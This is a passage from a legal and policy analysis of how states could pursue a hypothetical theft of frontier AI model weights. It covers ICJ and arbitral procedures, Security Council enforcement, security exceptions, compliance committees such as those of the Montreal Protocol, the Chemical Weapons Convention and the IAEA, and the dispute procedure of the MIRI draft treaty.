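Even without standing declarations, the major powers have accepted some compromissory clauses, and other states have used these to sue them. The major powers have sometimes withdrawn from the agreements after being sued. In 2005, after losing cases to Germany and Mexico, the United States left the protocol that gave the Court jurisdiction over consular disputes. In 2018, it withdrew from a similar protocol on diplomatic relations and ended a 1955 friendship treaty that Iran had used to sue it.

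### State B's claim from filing to judgment

Suppose the AI treaty has a compromissory clause naming the ICJ, and State A joined without excluding that clause. State B files an application together with a request for provisional measures, which are interim orders that protect the parties' rights until the judges decide the case.

The Court can act on this request before it has settled whether it has jurisdiction. It needs an apparent basis for jurisdiction, a plausible right, and a real and imminent risk of irreparable harm to that right. State B could ask the Court to order State A to:

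- close the security flaw, or take the developer's servers offline until engineers have closed it;
- preserve the access logs and the inspector's correspondence;
- give investigators the technical details they need to recognise the stolen files.

State B should have little trouble showing that the harm is irreparable, since nobody can recall copied weights. Urgency is harder to show. If State A closed the flaw the week after the theft, an order to close it would serve no purpose, and the request to preserve evidence would matter most. A good precedent for that request is the Court's January 2020 order that Myanmar preserve evidence of alleged genocide against the Rohingya. However, an order binds only the parties to the case, so it would not require State D to do anything about the copy there.

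Provisional measures are legally binding, as the Court held in *LaGrand* in 2001. In that case, it had ordered the United States to take all measures at its disposal to stop an execution, but Arizona carried it out the same day. Russia also ignored a March 2022 order to suspend its military operations in Ukraine.

State A would probably object next that the Court lacks jurisdiction. It might argue that its treaty duty did not cover this model, or that State B had not negotiated first. Such objections usually suspend proceedings on the merits. Nicaragua sued Germany in March 2024 over its support for Israel during the war in Gaza. AFP's *Germany urges top UN court to toss out Gaza genocide case* (2026) reports that two and a half years later the parties were still arguing about whether the Court could hear the case.

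If the claim proceeds, the parties exchange long written arguments and then argue the merits at public hearings. The judges would decide what the duty required of State A and whether ignoring the inspector for eight months breached it. They often leave compensation to a separate stage, where State B would have to prove that the breach caused its loss. The two governments could settle at any point, and many cases end that way.

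State C could bring the case instead. The Gambia, which had suffered no special injury, did so against Myanmar. On 19 November 2026, the Court ruled by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide. *The Court Finally Said the Word* (Amos, 2026) reports that the Court also found that Myanmar had failed to prevent genocide, because it knew or should have known of the serious risk. The Court ordered compensation but left the amount for later. Myanmar's government called the ruling unfair (AFP, *Myanmar says international court's genocide ruling unfair*, 2026).

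### Years in court, hours to copy

The following table gives times counted from the start of each case. It includes two arbitrations under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, both discussed again below.

| Case | Interim order | Ruling on the breach | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Gambia v. Myanmar | 10 weeks | 7 years | Amount not yet set |
| Congo v. Uganda | 1 year | 6½ years | 22½ years to the award |
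| Costa Rica v. Nicaragua (wetland) | Under 4 months | 5 years | 7¼ years to the payment |
| *Arctic Sunrise* (arbitration) | 7 weeks | 22 months | 5½ years to the payment |
| South China Sea (arbitration) | None requested | 3½ years | None requested |

The Congo case took unusually long, partly because the two governments spent years trying to negotiate the amount. The two arbitrations reached a ruling faster than any of the three ICJ cases, but neither respondent took part, which eliminated at least one round of argument.

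A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which a connection of one gigabit per second can transfer in a little over two hours. In 2023, the weights of Meta's LLaMA model were on public file-sharing networks about a week after Meta began giving researchers access to them. The ICJ's order to Russia in 2022 took 18 days, which was exceptionally quick. A gang that wanted to publish State A's model would have finished long before then.

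A court is therefore the wrong institution for containing a leak. It could still be worth using several years later to seek compensation, challenge weak supervision of the developer's next model, or obtain an authoritative interpretation of the duty. Even then, if the judgment came seven years after the theft, models that run on any laptop might outperform the stolen one, and State A might have changed its security laws twice.

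### Enforcement through the Security Council

A judgment is binding and cannot be appealed. The UN Secretary-General said on the Court's 80th anniversary that the UN Charter makes respect for the Court's rulings mandatory, according to Radio Algérie's *Guterres Emphasizes the Mandatory Respect for the Rulings* (2026). But the Court has no police, so if State A did not comply, State B could turn to the Security Council under Article 94(2) of the Charter, which allows the Council to make recommendations or decide on measures to give effect to the judgment.

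The Security Council can choose whether to act under Article 94(2) of the UN Charter, and each permanent member can veto a resolution, even one about a judgment against itself. If State A were the United States or China, the article would be almost useless. It might help against a state with no veto and no permanent member willing to use one for it, but the Council has never imposed measures to enforce an ICJ judgment. The article does not cover arbitral awards.

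The judgment would still help State B outside the Council. Once the Court has ruled against State A and set the amount it owes, State B can take proportionate countermeasures until State A pays, without risking a later ruling that State A committed no breach.

### What major powers did when they lost

**Nicaragua v. United States.** In 1984, Nicaragua sued the United States over its support for the Contra rebels and the mining of Nicaraguan harbours. Anticipating the case, the United States had changed its standing declaration three days before Nicaragua filed, to exclude disputes with Central American states. But it had promised six months' notice of termination in its 1946 declaration, and the Court held it to that promise. The United States stopped taking part in January 1985 and gave notice ending the declaration that October.

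The Court ruled on 27 June 1986 that the United States had unlawfully used force and intervened in Nicaragua, and that it owed reparation. In October, the United States vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for compliance. Eleven members voted in favour, and the United Kingdom, France and Thailand abstained. A new Nicaraguan government, which wanted better relations with Washington and was receiving American aid, dropped the case in September 1991 before the Court had set the compensation, and the United States never paid any.

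The Court did apply one American reservation, which excluded disputes under a multilateral treaty unless every treaty party affected by the decision was also before the Court. The judges therefore could not apply the UN Charter and relied on customary law, which contained similar rules on force and intervention. State B could not fall back on customary law, because nobody has established a customary duty to secure model weights. A reservation of this kind could therefore defeat its claim completely.

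The Philippines began the South China Sea arbitration against China in January 2013. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a party can start arbitration alone, and if the other side refuses to appoint an arbitrator, the president of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea appoints one. China refused to take part, arguing that the dispute was really about sovereignty and maritime boundaries. The convention does not cover sovereignty over land, and in 2006 China had excluded boundary disputes from compulsory procedures.

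The arbitrators in the Philippines' case against China treated a Chinese position paper as an objection to jurisdiction and rejected most of it. On 12 July 2016, they found that China had no legal basis for claiming historic rights to resources within its "nine-dash line", and that it had violated Philippine rights by interfering with fishing and building an artificial island. China called the award null and void.

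China's later conduct has depended more on its relations with Manila than on the award. Filipino fishermen returned to Scarborough Shoal in October 2016, after the new Philippine president, Rodrigo Duterte, visited Beijing and set the award aside in practice. When relations worsened, Chinese coast guard ships used water cannon against Philippine vessels at the shoal and elsewhere. In September 2025, China announced a nature reserve there. The award gave the Philippines a legal position that many other governments now cite, but the country did not gain control of its waters.

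Russia seized the *Arctic Sunrise*, a Dutch-flagged Greenpeace ship, in September 2013 after a protest at an oil platform, and detained the 30 people on board. The Netherlands began arbitration two weeks later. Because the arbitral tribunal did not exist yet, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea heard the Dutch request for urgent measures. It ordered Russia to release the ship and everyone on board once the Netherlands posted a bond of €3.6 million.

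Russia did not take part and denied that the tribunal had jurisdiction. Russian courts had begun releasing the detainees on bail days before the order. An amnesty ended the prosecutions in December, and the ship was free by the following summer. In 2015, the arbitrators found that Russia had acted unlawfully, and in 2017 they awarded the Netherlands about €5.4 million. In 2019, the two governments announced a settlement under which Russia paid €2.7 million, half the award.

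This is the most encouraging of the three cases for State B, but the circumstances were favourable. The sum was trivial for Russia, the detainees had gone home years earlier, and the agreement didn't require Russia to accept that the arbitrators had been right. State B is claiming $550 million and might obtain a fraction of that, probably in an agreement that doesn't call the payment reparation.

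None of the three respondents prevented a ruling by staying away. The ICJ and arbitral tribunals can proceed without a party, though they must satisfy themselves that they have jurisdiction and that the claim is well founded. An absent state also gives up the chance to explain technical facts that only it knows. State A might therefore appear in order to contest jurisdiction and leave if it loses, as the United States did.

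A state might also put pressure on the judges themselves. On 9 October 2026, the United States imposed sanctions on the International Criminal Court (ICC) as an institution, after sanctioning many of its judges and prosecutors individually. A Moscow court had sentenced nine of the ICC's elected officials in December 2025. The ICC's president described both measures to the General Assembly (Akane, 2026, *Presentation of the Court's Annual Report to the United Nations*). The ICC tries individuals, so it could not hear State B's claim. But an arbitrator asked to rule on the security of a major power's leading AI company might well consider those sanctions before accepting.

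### National security as a defence

State A may argue in court that how it protects its most capable AI models is a matter of national security that outsiders have no right to judge. How far this argument succeeds depends mainly on the treaty's wording, as a World Trade Organization (WTO) dispute illustrates.

In 2016, Russia restricted Ukrainian road and rail traffic crossing its territory to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Ukraine complained that this breached WTO rules on transit. Russia relied on the security exception in Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which lets a state take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain situations, including war or another emergency in international relations. Russia argued that only the state invoking the exception could decide whether it applied. The United States, which was not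 a party to the dispute, supported that reading.

In *Russia: Traffic in Transit* (2019), the panel disagreed with both governments. It divided the exception into parts:

1. The panel decides for itself whether there was a war or an emergency in international relations, and whether the state acted during it. Ordinary political or economic quarrels are not enough.
2. The state decides what its essential security interests are, but must do so in good faith.
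3. The state decides what is necessary to protect them, provided that the measures could plausibly have something to do with those interests.

Russia won under this test because its conflict with Ukraine was obviously an emergency and closing transit routes was plausibly connected to it. But the panel had established that it could review the defence. In 2022, other panels rejected the United States' use of the same exception to defend its tariffs on steel and aluminium, because global overcapacity in steel was not an emergency in international relations. The United States replied that WTO panels had no authority to review its security decisions.

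It also appealed, which in practice blocked the rulings, because the WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear new appeals since December 2019. The United States had blocked new appointments, which left the body with fewer than the three members it needs for a case, and it has had no members since the last one's term ended in November 2020. A government that loses before a panel can still appeal, and the panel's report then has no binding effect. China, the European Union and the United Kingdom have joined an interim arrangement that replaces appeals with arbitration, but the United States has not.

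The leak could lead to a WTO dispute if State B stopped exporting chip-making equipment and State A complained. Under the 2019 test, State B would have a reasonable defence while criminals were attacking its networks, but a weaker one a year after the attacks had stopped.

If an AI treaty copied the wording of Article XXI, State A could claim that revealing its security arrangements was dangerous, and the judges could ask little more than whether the claim was honest. If the treaty instead allowed only measures that "are necessary", the tribunal could decide necessity for itself. The ICJ drew this distinction in the Nicaragua case. The friendship treaty between the two countries lacked Article XXI's words "it considers", so the judges examined the American security defence themselves and rejected it.

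### Proving a case with secret evidence

State B's lawyers would need the inspector's report, the developer's access logs and a description of the flaw. State A would regard all of them as secret, with some justification, because a detailed account of how thieves entered one system may help others enter a similar one. State B may have traced the attack to the stolen model by intercepting the attackers' communications, and it too may want to protect its secrets, even if that means losing the case.

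The ICJ can ask a party for documents and formally note a refusal, but it cannot compel disclosure. In *Corfu Channel*, the United Kingdom refused to hand over naval orders on grounds of secrecy, and the Court drew no conclusion against it. In *Djibouti v. France*, the Court accepted that France had acted in good faith when it withheld, for security reasons, an investigation file containing intelligence material. It found that France had breached the treaty only by not explaining its refusal properly, and it treated that finding as sufficient satisfaction.

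*Corfu Channel* would also help State B prove its case. The Court recognised that a victim often cannot get direct proof of what happened on territory under another state's exclusive control, so judges may rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, as long as it leaves no room for reasonable doubt. State B might combine a leaked copy of the inspector's warning with public technical analysis of the theft and State A's silence about its logs. This evidence could be enough to prove the breach, but it would be less likely to prove that the thieves used the particular flaw described in the report, which State B must show to get compensation.

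Arbitration protects secrets better than the Court does, because the parties can agree on closed hearings, cleared lawyers and a confidential award. They could also appoint a neutral expert who examines the logs inside State A and reports only the conclusions, such as whether the thieves entered through the reported flaw. Major powers already let foreign inspectors count missiles under arms control treaties, but letting an outsider read a leading AI company's security logs would be more intrusive. State A might agree to it only if the expert's questions were fixed in advance.

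### Asking for an advisory opinion

If State A has not accepted any court's jurisdiction, other governments could seek an advisory opinion from the ICJ through the UN. Article 96 of the UN Charter lets the General Assembly or the Security Council request one on any legal question, and the Assembly can authorise other UN organs and specialised agencies to do so. No permanent member has a veto in the Assembly. Advisory proceedings have no respondent, so State A cannot prevent the opinion by withholding consent.

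The General Assembly could ask the Court for an advisory opinion on what international law requires states to do to prevent the theft of frontier model weights, and what the consequences are if they fail. The main weakness of a claim today is the lack of an established duty outside a treaty, and an answer would fill that gap. The climate opinion took about 28 months from the request in March 2023. According to the United Nations text, it dealt with legal consequences in general, not for any particular state or group of states. A similar opinion on model weights would not find that a particular state had broken the law or award anything to another state.

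A request for an advisory opinion on State A's conduct in particular would meet the objection that the Court should not decide a dispute between states without their consent. In 1923, the ICJ's predecessor declined to give an opinion on Eastern Carelia because the question concerned a dispute between Finland and Soviet Russia, and Russia refused to take part. The modern Court is more willing to answer. In 2019, it advised that the United Kingdom should end its administration of the Chagos Islands as rapidly as possible, over British objections that the matter was a bilateral dispute with Mauritius. The United Kingdom said the opinion was not binding, but in 2025 it signed a treaty recognising Mauritian sovereignty while keeping the military base on Diego Garcia.

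The Chagos opinion shows that advisory opinions can weaken a major power's position over time. But Mauritius also had broad support in the General Assembly and a claim about decolonisation, on which the law was well developed. There is hardly any law on model weights. Asking the Court too early is risky because the judges might reply that the duty to prevent harm does not extend to AI models, and careless governments would then cite that answer. States that want a customary duty would do better to build up some national laws and official statements before they ask.

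Negotiators can also agree to make an advisory opinion binding. Under the 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations, the ICJ's opinion on a dispute between the UN and a member is decisive for both. An AI treaty could do something similar if it set up an agency that the General Assembly authorised to request opinions. This would still require State A's consent to the treaty, so State A could object to binding opinions just as it could object to a court.

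### A clause for the treaty and the likely reservations

The model clause in the Swiss FDFA handbook lets either party refer any dispute that negotiation cannot settle to the ICJ, though a state can opt out when it joins the treaty. An AI treaty would need a faster and more discreet process, so arbitration is the better choice. The Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague already provides staff and facilities for tribunals. It administered 251 cases in 2025, 53 of them new (Permanent Court of Arbitration (2026)).

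A drafter could write:

1. Any party may refer a dispute about this treaty to arbitration if negotiations have not settled it within 60 days.
2. Each side appoints one arbitrator within 30 days. If a side fails to do so, the President of the ICJ makes the appointment. A party's absence does not stop the case.
3. From the day a party complains, a standing emergency panel may issue binding interim orders within 14 days, including orders to repair a flaw and preserve logs.
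4. A party may withhold secret material from its opponent, but must show it to an independent expert from an agreed list, who reports only the conclusions the tribunal needs.
5. No party may make a reservation to this article.

Under the second paragraph, China and Russia could not have blocked their cases by refusing to appoint arbitrators, just as they could not under the law of the sea convention. The third deals with delay. Fourteen days is still too long to contain the first copies, but it is short enough to secure the developer's other models and the evidence. The fourth protects genuine secrets without letting secrecy decide the case.

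The fifth paragraph is the most likely to fail. The United States and China might refuse to join if it is included, and would probably attach reservations like those they and other major powers have used before if it is left out.

| Likely reservation | Where states have used something similar | Effect on State B's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Separate consent for every case | United States, Genocide Convention | No case unless State A agrees after the leak |
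| Complete opt-out from the clause | China, Genocide Convention | No case |
| Exclusion of military activities | China, Russia, France and the United Kingdom, law of the sea convention | Possibly no case if State A's armed forces use the model |
| Exclusion of matters that the state itself considers domestic or security-related | United States, 1946 standing declaration (domestic matters) | Little review beyond good faith |

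The military exclusion would be broader than it appears, because armed forces use commercial frontier models and State A could therefore describe almost any leading developer's security as a military matter. A drafter could limit the exclusion to systems built only for military use, but a government that wanted the exclusion might object.

Reciprocity gives the major powers some reason not to opt out of the clause, because under the handbook's model a party that opts out cannot use it against others. If the United States and China both opted out, neither could bring the other before a tribunal over a leak from one of the other's developers. Each may consider that a fair exchange for never having to answer a claim itself, which is roughly the position both have taken towards the ICJ for decades.

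A more promising compromise is to let states opt out of compensation claims but not the emergency panel. State A would then avoid the risk of a $550 million award, but other parties could still quickly obtain an order to fix a security flaw. Even a state that does not intend to pay for a leak might accept this, because it and its rivals equally need each other's weights to stay out of criminals' hands.

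## Compliance committees and treaty councils

Many treaties set up their own body to deal with suspected breaches, so governments can raise a problem without suing. A state usually accepts the procedure by joining the treaty, which makes it easier to start than a court case. Environmental treaties tend to have committees that help parties that are struggling to comply. The treaties on chemical and nuclear weapons have councils that can demand corrections and alert the UN Security Council. The table also includes the MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues' proposed treaty to halt superintelligence.

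| Treaty | Who starts the procedure | Who investigates | Who decides, and by what vote | Harshest outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol (ozone) | Another party, the secretariat or the struggling party itself | A committee of ten parties, which visits only by invitation | All the parties; two-thirds if they cannot agree | Suspension of treaty rights |
| Paris Agreement (climate) | The party itself, or the committee in a few narrow cases | A committee of twelve experts | The same committee; three-quarters if it cannot agree | A finding that a party has not filed a required document |
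| Chemical Weapons Convention | Any party | The treaty's inspectors | All the parties; two-thirds if they cannot agree | Suspension of rights, a call for sanctions, referral to the UN |
| Nuclear safeguards | Inspectors, through their Director General | The same inspectors | A board of 35 states; simple majority | Referral to the Security Council |
| MIRI draft | Any party | A technical body or special inspectors | The United States and China at first; consensus | Surrender of AI hardware, a call for sanctions or Protective Actions |

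### The ozone committee and Russia

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The UN Environment Programme's *Annex II* (1998) sets out the protocol's non-compliance procedure. A party that complains about another must supply supporting information. The secretariat forwards the complaint to the accused party within two weeks, and that party normally has three months to reply. The Implementation Committee then tries to establish the facts and causes and looks for an amicable solution. No party involved in the matter may help write or adopt the committee's recommendations, even if it sits on the committee.

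The Meeting of the Parties makes the final decision. Its indicative list of measures, in the *Handbook Montreal Protocol Ozone*, begins with assistance such as funding and training, followed by cautions and, as a last resort, the suspension of rights under the protocol, including trading rights. States have found this procedure easier to use than formal litigation. UNEP noted in 1998 that no party had yet used the ozone treaties' dispute-settlement procedure, while the committee had already dealt with several former communist countries.

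Russia was the most important of them. Industrialised countries had to stop producing chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators, by 1 January 1996. In May 1995, Russia and four other countries in the region announced that they expected to miss the deadline. The committee treated the announcement as a request for help. That December, the parties recommended international funding for Russia, but made it conditional on regular progress reports and limits on Russia's CFC exports. Russia objected to the export limits, but the other parties adopted the decision anyway. Foreign donors later paid Russian factories to close, and the last of them stopped making CFCs in December 2000, nearly five years late.

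Russia, a permanent member of the Security Council, changed course under a committee's supervision. But it was short of money at the time and had little reason to keep making an obsolete refrigerant. Governments with leading AI companies don't need foreign grants to fix insecure servers, and they regard frontier models as one of their most valuable assets. A committee for weight security would need something else to offer or withhold, such as access to AI chips.

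### The Paris committee

The Paris Agreement's committee is gentler still. Article 15 describes it as "non-adversarial and non-punitive", and one party cannot bring a complaint against another. A state can ask the committee for help with its own difficulties. The committee can also act on its own initiative if a state has failed to file certain documents, such as its national climate plan. If a state's reports contain serious and persistent inconsistencies, the committee can act only with that state's consent. It may suggest an action plan or put the state in touch with sources of finance, but it does not judge whether a climate plan is ambitious enough.

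If an AI treaty copied this arrangement, State B could not complain about the leak. The committee could point out that State A had not filed its annual report on weight security, but it could not examine whether the security was adequate. One advantage is that a state risks very little by admitting that it needs help, which is useful while many governments are still learning how to keep weights secure.

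### Chemical weapons and the Syrian case

Proposals for AI agreements often draw on weapons treaties instead. For example, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) draws on the nuclear and chemical weapons regimes in its plan for pausing large training runs.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), and an Executive Council of 41 states. Article XII sets out the response to a breach:

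1. The Council asks the party to correct the problem by a certain date.
2. If the party fails to do so, the Conference, in which all the parties vote, may restrict or suspend its rights on the Council's recommendation.
3. If the breach could seriously damage the treaty's purpose, the Conference may recommend collective measures, such as sanctions.
4. In particularly grave cases, the Conference takes the matter to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council.

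Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. In 2017, Russia vetoed the renewal of a joint UN and OPCW team that had been identifying who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The convention's parties could act without the Security Council, and in June 2018 they voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW identify perpetrators itself. In April 2020, its new team found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in 2017.

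The Executive Council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and facilities. Syria did not comply, and on 21 April 2021 the Conference of the States Parties suspended some of its rights by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions. Syria could no longer vote in the Conference or the Council, stand for election to the Council or hold office in the organisation. Russia and China voted against the suspension but could not veto it.

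The suspension showed that a large majority can condemn a state that has a powerful protector. It had little practical effect, and Syria began to cooperate fully only after President Assad's government fell in December 2024. Losing a vote would probably affect a major power even less, unless the treaty body made decisions that power cared about.

In October 2021, 45 parties also used the convention's procedures to formally question Russia about the poisoning of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent. Russia replied within the ten days the convention allows, largely with questions of its own, and the parties did not suspend its rights.

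### Nuclear referral and the Iranian snapback

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. If its inspectors find non-compliance, its Board of Governors must call on the state to correct the problem and must report the matter to the Security Council. No single country can block this decision, because the Board decides by a simple majority of those voting. The Security Council can then impose binding sanctions, but any permanent member can veto them.

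The International Atomic Energy Agency's Board of Governors found in September 2005 that Iran had breached its safeguards agreement by concealing nuclear activities, and voted 27 to 3 in February 2006 to report Iran to the UN Security Council. With Russia and China's agreement, the Council adopted four rounds of sanctions between 2006 and 2010. In 2015, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in a deal with six major powers and the European Union, and the Council agreed to lift the sanctions.

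The United States and its allies worried that Russia or China would veto new sanctions if Iran later broke the deal. The negotiators dealt with this through a mechanism known as snapback, which the Council adopted in Resolution 2231:

1. A participant in the deal notifies the Council of what it believes is significant non-performance.
2. The Council has 30 days to adopt a resolution that *continues* the lifting of sanctions.
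3. If it does not adopt one, the old sanctions return automatically.

Snapback reverses the effect of a veto. Normally, a permanent member of the Security Council can protect an ally by vetoing sanctions. Under snapback, sanctions return unless the Council passes a resolution to keep them lifted, and any permanent member that wants them back can veto that resolution.

On 12 June 2025, the IAEA Board again found Iran in breach of its obligations, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities the next day. France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered snapback on 28 August. On 19 September, a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted received four of the nine votes it needed, so nobody had to use a veto. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also received four votes. The sanctions returned on the night of 27 September.

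Russia, China and Iran all rejected the return as legally invalid. Snapback can formally restore obligations without the consent of every major power, but it can't make those powers enforce them. It also needs clear rules on who may use it. In 2020, the United States tried to trigger the mechanism two years after leaving the deal, and 13 of the Council's 15 members held that it no longer could.

The nuclear system has also never had to discipline one of the strongest states. The Board has reported Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria to the Security Council, but none of the permanent members. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes all five as nuclear-weapon states, and they accept inspections only at facilities they volunteer. A treaty on frontier AI could not exempt the United States and China in this way, because most of the models are theirs.

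### The aviation council's finding against Russia

In 2025, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN technical agency, ruled against Russia over the downing of Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17. A missile brought down the plane over eastern Ukraine on 17 July 2014, killing all 298 people on board. Australia and the Netherlands brought the case before ICAO's Council in March 2022, according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL). They relied on Article 84 of the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, which allows the Council to decide disputes between parties to the treaty.

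The Council has 36 member states and decides by majority. Article 84 bars any member from voting in a dispute to which it is a party, and Russia had in any case lost its seat in 2022. According to ICAO, the case concerned Article 3 *bis* of the convention, which requires states to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. Russia took part in the proceedings for two years, then withdrew in June 2024. In May 2025, the Council held that the claims were "well founded in fact and in law". It had never before decided the merits of a dispute between states.

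The applicants then turned to reparation and asked the Council to order Russia to negotiate with them, according to the Dutch government's *ICAO Council* (2025) announcement. Russia instead appealed to the ICJ on 18 September 2025. AP (2025) reports that Russia contested the decision "on all grounds", including jurisdiction and the findings of fact. According to The Moscow Times (2025), Russia argued that the Chicago Convention does not apply in armed conflict and that investigators had disregarded its evidence.

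Article 86 of the convention suspends a Council decision of this kind until the appeal is over. In November 2026, the Russian foreign ministry was still presenting its case as a way to expose the bias of the investigators and courts that had blamed Russia, according to ПРАЙМ's *Россия в суде ООН намерена вскрыть предвзятость расследователей по MH17* (2026). Three weeks later, The Hague Insider's *Dutch government’s MH17 costs rise to €220 million* (2026) reported that Russia was delaying the compensation proceedings and that the disaster had cost the Dutch government more than €220 million.

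The finding has still been useful to the applicants. In the Dutch government's *Statement by the Joint Investigation Team Member States* (September 2026), five governments cited it and a similar ruling by the European Court of Human Rights as a major step towards accountability. Russia has also lost influence in ICAO. The Ukrainian news agency UNN reports that Russia did not put forward a candidate for the ICAO Council in November 2026, after Ukraine, the United States and European countries had taken a joint position. The war in Ukraine probably explains this better than the MH17 decision does.

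The Council could rule against Russia because no state had a veto and the accused could not vote. It also had evidence from an international criminal investigation that had lasted years, and a Dutch court had convicted three men in 2022. Foreign investigators could eventually collect missile fragments from the field where they fell. State B would not have comparable evidence, because the logs of a theft from State A's developer would remain on servers in State A.

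### The procedure in the MIRI draft

Research on AI agreements has focused more on technical ways of detecting violations than on procedures like these. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), for instance, compares eight proposals for controlling AI hardware but does not cover dispute resolution or penalties. The MIRI draft, however, does contain a fast procedure.

Under Article XI of the draft treaty, any party may raise a concern about another. The accused party must acknowledge it within 36 hours and provide clarification within 5 days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If this does not settle the matter, the complaining party can take it to the Executive Council, which may ask the treaty's technical body for more documents or hold closed technical sessions. If the Council finds a violation, it can order extra monitoring or restrictions, require the party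 to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend Protective Actions, the treaty's term for measures up to military force.

The complaining party can also request a challenge inspection of a suspected site under Article X. Once the Council approves, the host country must give access within 24 hours. Officials may watch the site in the meantime and search people and vehicles leaving it. Both the inspected party and the requesting party must accept the inspectors, and no party has to allow more than 20 such inspections a year.

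All of this depends on the Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. Article X requires their consensus for a challenge inspection, and Article III requires it for all "proactive" decisions, without defining the word. China could argue that a finding against the United States isn't proactive because it responds to a complaint. But the draft has no other voting rule for the Council, and a majority of two members would still require both. Unlike the Montreal and aviation procedures, the draft doesn't bar an accused member from taking part.

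The United States or China could therefore block both an inspection and an adverse finding, whether the accused state was itself or an ally. A country with no ally on the Council would have no such protection, so the procedure would be strictest for the states that matter least to frontier AI.

Excluding the accused member would not work in a council of two, because the accuser would be the only judge. A larger council could use the rule. With seven members and a two-thirds majority, for example, four of the remaining six would have to support a finding. The draft allows the Council to expand but keeps it small so that it can act quickly, and on the view that no agreement can work without both countries.

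The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule for challenge inspections. Each one goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused can vote. The MIRI draft cites the convention as its model for these inspections but requires its own council to approve each one. If the draft copied the convention's rule, a council with only two members would have nobody left to vote when one accused the other, so every inspection would go ahead.

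Consensus does give each council member one form of pressure, because some activities need the approval of both. Article IV prohibits training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations and requires written approval from American and Chinese inspectors for those above 10<sup>22</sup>. Either side may refuse, and the draft does not limit the reasons, so China could withhold approval for American training runs until the United States repaired a security flaw. As with snapback, the accused state would need the agreement of others to proceed. But the runs would be small by current standards, so the delay might do little harm, and the United States could hold up Chinese runs in return.

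### Whether the draft covers stolen weights

The MIRI draft contains no duty to keep model weights secure. Its main obligations concern training, chips and research. An appendix on what governments could do today recommends better security for AI projects, to prevent proliferation to terrorists and rogue states, but this recommendation is not part of the treaty. State B could try to rely on Article I, which bars parties from permitting activities that materially advance towards superintelligence. That would be a weak argument if criminals had used the stolen model only to attack computer networks.

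The chip rules would make some uses of a stolen model harder, but would not reliably stop anyone from running it. They require monitoring of any group of chips with more computing power or memory than 16 Nvidia H100 processors. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total and cost about $500,000 in 2025. A gang could therefore fit a trillion-weight model of about 1,000 gigabytes on a legal, unmonitored set of chips, with about 280 gigabytes left for the model's working data.

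The draft is meant to prevent the development of more capable models, so it allows the use of existing ones and limits only their further training. A government that wanted to use the draft's procedure for leaks would have to add an article on weight security that covers existing models as well as new ones.

### Responding to unclear evidence

The MIRI procedure has few formal steps between a request for clarification and a finding of violation. Evidence about a suspected security failure will often be unclear. For example, an inspector may have seen only part of a system, or an unusual data transfer may have been a routine backup.

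Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest a series of increasingly severe responses for a body that checks compliance. They are writing about rules on large-scale computing, but their approach suits weight security too:

1. **Ask for clarification.** State A explains what the inspector saw and what its developer has done about it.
2. **Investigate one area closely.** Inspectors examine the suspect data centre more often and interview more of its staff. The cost gives State A a reason to keep clear records.
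3. **Use more intrusive methods.** With State A's cooperation, more people see more sensitive information than the treaty normally allows.
4. **Pause the activity.** In an extreme case, the developer turns off some or all of its computing clusters during the investigation.
5. **Apply part of a penalty.** This deters a state from committing many small, ambiguous violations that add up to a serious one.

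A pause would be especially useful while thieves might still have access to the developer's systems. However, turning off chips doesn't protect weights if a copy is on a storage server that is still online, so the order would have to cover every place where the developer keeps them. A pause might also cost a frontier developer tens of millions of dollars in a few days, and a rival government could make a false accusation to cause that loss.

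State A might refuse to cooperate at any stage. Baker and colleagues note that a treaty could define refusal as a violation in itself and also presume that it indicates a more serious one. This would help State B, which could prove that State A had shut out the inspectors even if it could not prove what they would have found.

### The leak under both designs

Suppose the fictional AI treaty had a committee like the Montreal Protocol's, and State B complained on 1 February, soon after the attack. The secretariat would send the complaint to State A by 15 February, and State A would have until mid-May to reply. The committee might not receive the file until 1 August. If it met in October and the parties decided in December, ten months would have passed since the complaint. By then, State A would probably have fixed the flaw or suffered another theft.

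The facilitative design would be more useful before the theft. When State A's inspector first reported the flaw, the government could have told the committee that its developer lacked the expertise to fix it, and the committee could have arranged for foreign engineers to help. A smaller country that hosts data centres for foreign AI companies might well accept such an offer. But State A ignored its inspector for eight months, and a committee cannot help a government that does not report the problem or answer questions about it.

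Under a procedure like the one in the MIRI draft, with an added duty to keep weights secure, State A would have to acknowledge the complaint by 2 February and explain itself by 6 February. If the Council approved an inspection on 7 February, inspectors could enter the data centre the next day. Like an emergency order from an arbitration panel, the inspection would come too late to protect the stolen weights but could protect the developer's next model.

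The Council could then order monitoring until the developer had repaired the flaw. Requiring State A to give up chips would make less sense, because the thieves did not steal chips. But if State A were the United States or China, it could stop the procedure after giving its explanation on 6 February.

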